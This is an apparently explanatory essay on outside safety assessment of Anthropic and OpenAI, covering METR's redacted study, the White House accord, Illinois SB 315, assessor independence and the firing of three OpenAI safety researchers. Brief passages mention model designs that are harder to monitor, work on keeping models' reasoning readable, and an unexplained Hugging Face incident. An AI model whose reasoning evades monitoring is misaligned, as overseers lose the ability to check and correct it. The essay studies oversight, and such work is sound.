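Readers cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern about research methods, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. But a reader who doubts those conclusions mostly has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Much of the study took place before METR's six employees moved in, so later reports may contain more evidence.

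The study also let an outsider compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

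Suppose, as an invented example, that the best estimate is 1.9 and the company thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within 0.3 of it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 37 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", would give the more likely answer but leave out the substantial chance that it is wrong.

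METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders without access to the private report could hardly have made this criticism so precisely.

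None of these published findings has visibly delayed or stopped a model. OpenAI slowed model development for a time after the Hugging Face incident, but it might have done so without any outside investigation. METR's November study reached people outside the company, some of whom called for new rules on using AI to build AI.

### A White House accord and an Illinois law

Both companies' arrangements are also connected to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which calls for internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. This structure resembles the three lines model but adds an outsider and a committee to hear the results.

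The accord does not define independence or set penalties. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer might therefore count as independent, and the accord would not penalize a company that ignored its evaluator's advice. The choice between an auditor and an evaluator also matters, because an evaluator might only measure what a model does and leave the company to interpret the result. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. He finds this plausible, which mainly shows that the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

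Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Developers must also publish a safety framework that includes an explanation of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

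Charnock and colleagues quote a clause that requires developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audit therefore no longer depends on a chief executive's goodwill. But it concerns compliance with the law, so an auditor could confirm that a company has published the right framework without judging whether the framework's limits are strict enough. The developer also hires the auditor, as employers do in New York. In the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, auditors reported more truthfully when plants no longer chose or paid them.

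Outside assessment can mean a yearly audit or a permanent team in the company's offices. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels to distinguish such arrangements. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The researchers recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

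The scale helps readers judge how much to trust a clean report. After six weeks with a selection of OpenAI's tests, Transluce could find serious weaknesses in them, but it would need to see much more of the company to rule out that OpenAI had left out the worst results. The accord would be stronger if it required a particular level on the scale, because companies could not then meet it with whatever assessment was easiest to arrange.

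### Assessors who depend on the company

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the job.

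Financial dependence seems to be less of a problem. METR is funded by donations, according to its own description, though AI companies have given it free access to models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, which would have left Goodfire's researchers assessing their own employer, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

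Outside assessors can replace money more easily than access. METR can find another donor, but it needs Anthropic's permission to work inside Anthropic. A company may narrow its next agreement with an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, and an evaluator that fears this may soften parts of its report without being asked. Amodei and others have compared embedded assessors to the government examiners who work inside large banks. This overstates the assessors' independence, because an AI company can end their access if it dislikes what they write, while a bank cannot do the same to its examiners.

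METR's record is some evidence that it has not been captured by the companies it assesses. METR told readers that Anthropic's February report did not support the report's conclusion, that Anthropic had probably described an important estimate too confidently in August, and that METR's own November study was missing most of the best evidence. A captured evaluator would probably have left out at least one of these criticisms. However, readers cannot tell from published reports how many findings METR missed because it lacked access.

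Companies also have a reason to keep assessors out, because an assessor's notes can end up in court. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that while assessments remain voluntary, a developer that lets assessors in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. A law like SB 315 reduces this disadvantage because it requires every large developer in its scope to accept an audit.

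### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look. Staff may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management, according to Charnock and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues on outside reviews of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Employees have to believe they can talk safely before they will do this.

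In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company told the Associated Press that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI responded to the researchers' letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

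Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give their side in a letter to the company's oversight bodies:

- Korbak worked closely with METR while OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation, and tried to follow them as they stood. He has reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He discussed this with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
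- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. It failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers, and the three who were fired are likely to describe their own conduct favorably. In a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. They support that view more strongly if the researchers' account is accurate, though part of the damage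 doesn't depend on who is right.

An employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a weak safeguard knows that a colleague who dealt with METR lost his job and says those dealings were the reason. The employee doesn't know whether that is true either. If they are not on the approved list, OpenAI will also hear about it if they approach Apollo's team. Even a small perceived chance of dismissal may keep them quiet, since they gain little personally from reporting the problem.

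The approved list could still help some employees. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A written list does that for the people on it, who can talk to an assessor and later prove they had permission. OpenAI could also let everyone else raise concerns confidentially with the Safety and Security Committee, and protect anyone who does so in good faith. Transluce can already take its concerns directly to that committee.

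The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and signed a new agreement with METR a month later. It may have narrowed the work because of the dismissal, since the November terms fall far short of Altman's promise, but it may have planned a limited first phase anyway.

### Whether outsiders help the owner or provide cover

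A careful accountable owner can use an outside assessor to get a second opinion and a stronger argument for delay, but a less careful one can use the assessor's reputation as cover if something goes wrong.

The effect on safety depends partly on how the company's own staff react. In this invented example, outsiders find half of the serious faults that staff have missed:

| Situation | Faults that staff catch | Faults that outsiders then catch | Missed by both |
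|---|---|---|---|
| No outside assessor | 80% | – | 20% |
| Assessor added, staff as careful as before | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Assessor added, staff less careful | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Assessor added, staff much less careful | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In the third row, the outsiders find twice as many faults as in the second, but the company has gained nothing. The number of faults assessors find is therefore a poor measure of success. It would be better to check whether the company keeps the same number of people on internal testing, and whether they still find as many faults before the assessors arrive.

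There are good reasons to expect what the second row describes at some companies. Many of the ethics workers described earlier lost arguments because they had no evidence strong enough to justify delaying a launch. A vice-president would find it harder to dismiss a written finding from METR than a colleague's unease. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, and an outside assessor who shared their concern could have taken it to the board's committee. An owner who has received an unredacted report also cannot easily claim ignorance.

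But an outside review is easy to quote selectively, and someone who wants to launch will naturally remember the favorable part. Anthropic could truthfully tell a regulator that METR agreed catastrophic risk was low, and leave out that METR said in the same sentence that the early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed.

METR's review, published on November 5, covered models that Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier. Anthropic may have heard the criticism privately much earlier. If it didn't, the review could influence only decisions about later models. That is useful, but it leaves the original decision without an outside check.

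Giving assessors a veto would solve the timing problem, but it would create a worse one by making them partly responsible for launches. The owner could hold the assessor responsible for any launch it had not blocked, and the assessor would share the blame for decisions it later had to review. Internal auditors stay out of management decisions for the same reason. The approach that Charnock and colleagues recommend keeps the roles of assessor and owner separate, because a named executive has to respond to the findings and the company has to publish what it will do. Their proposal would be stronger if that executive had to answer the assessor's open recommendations in writing before signing off on any major release or wide internal use of a new model.
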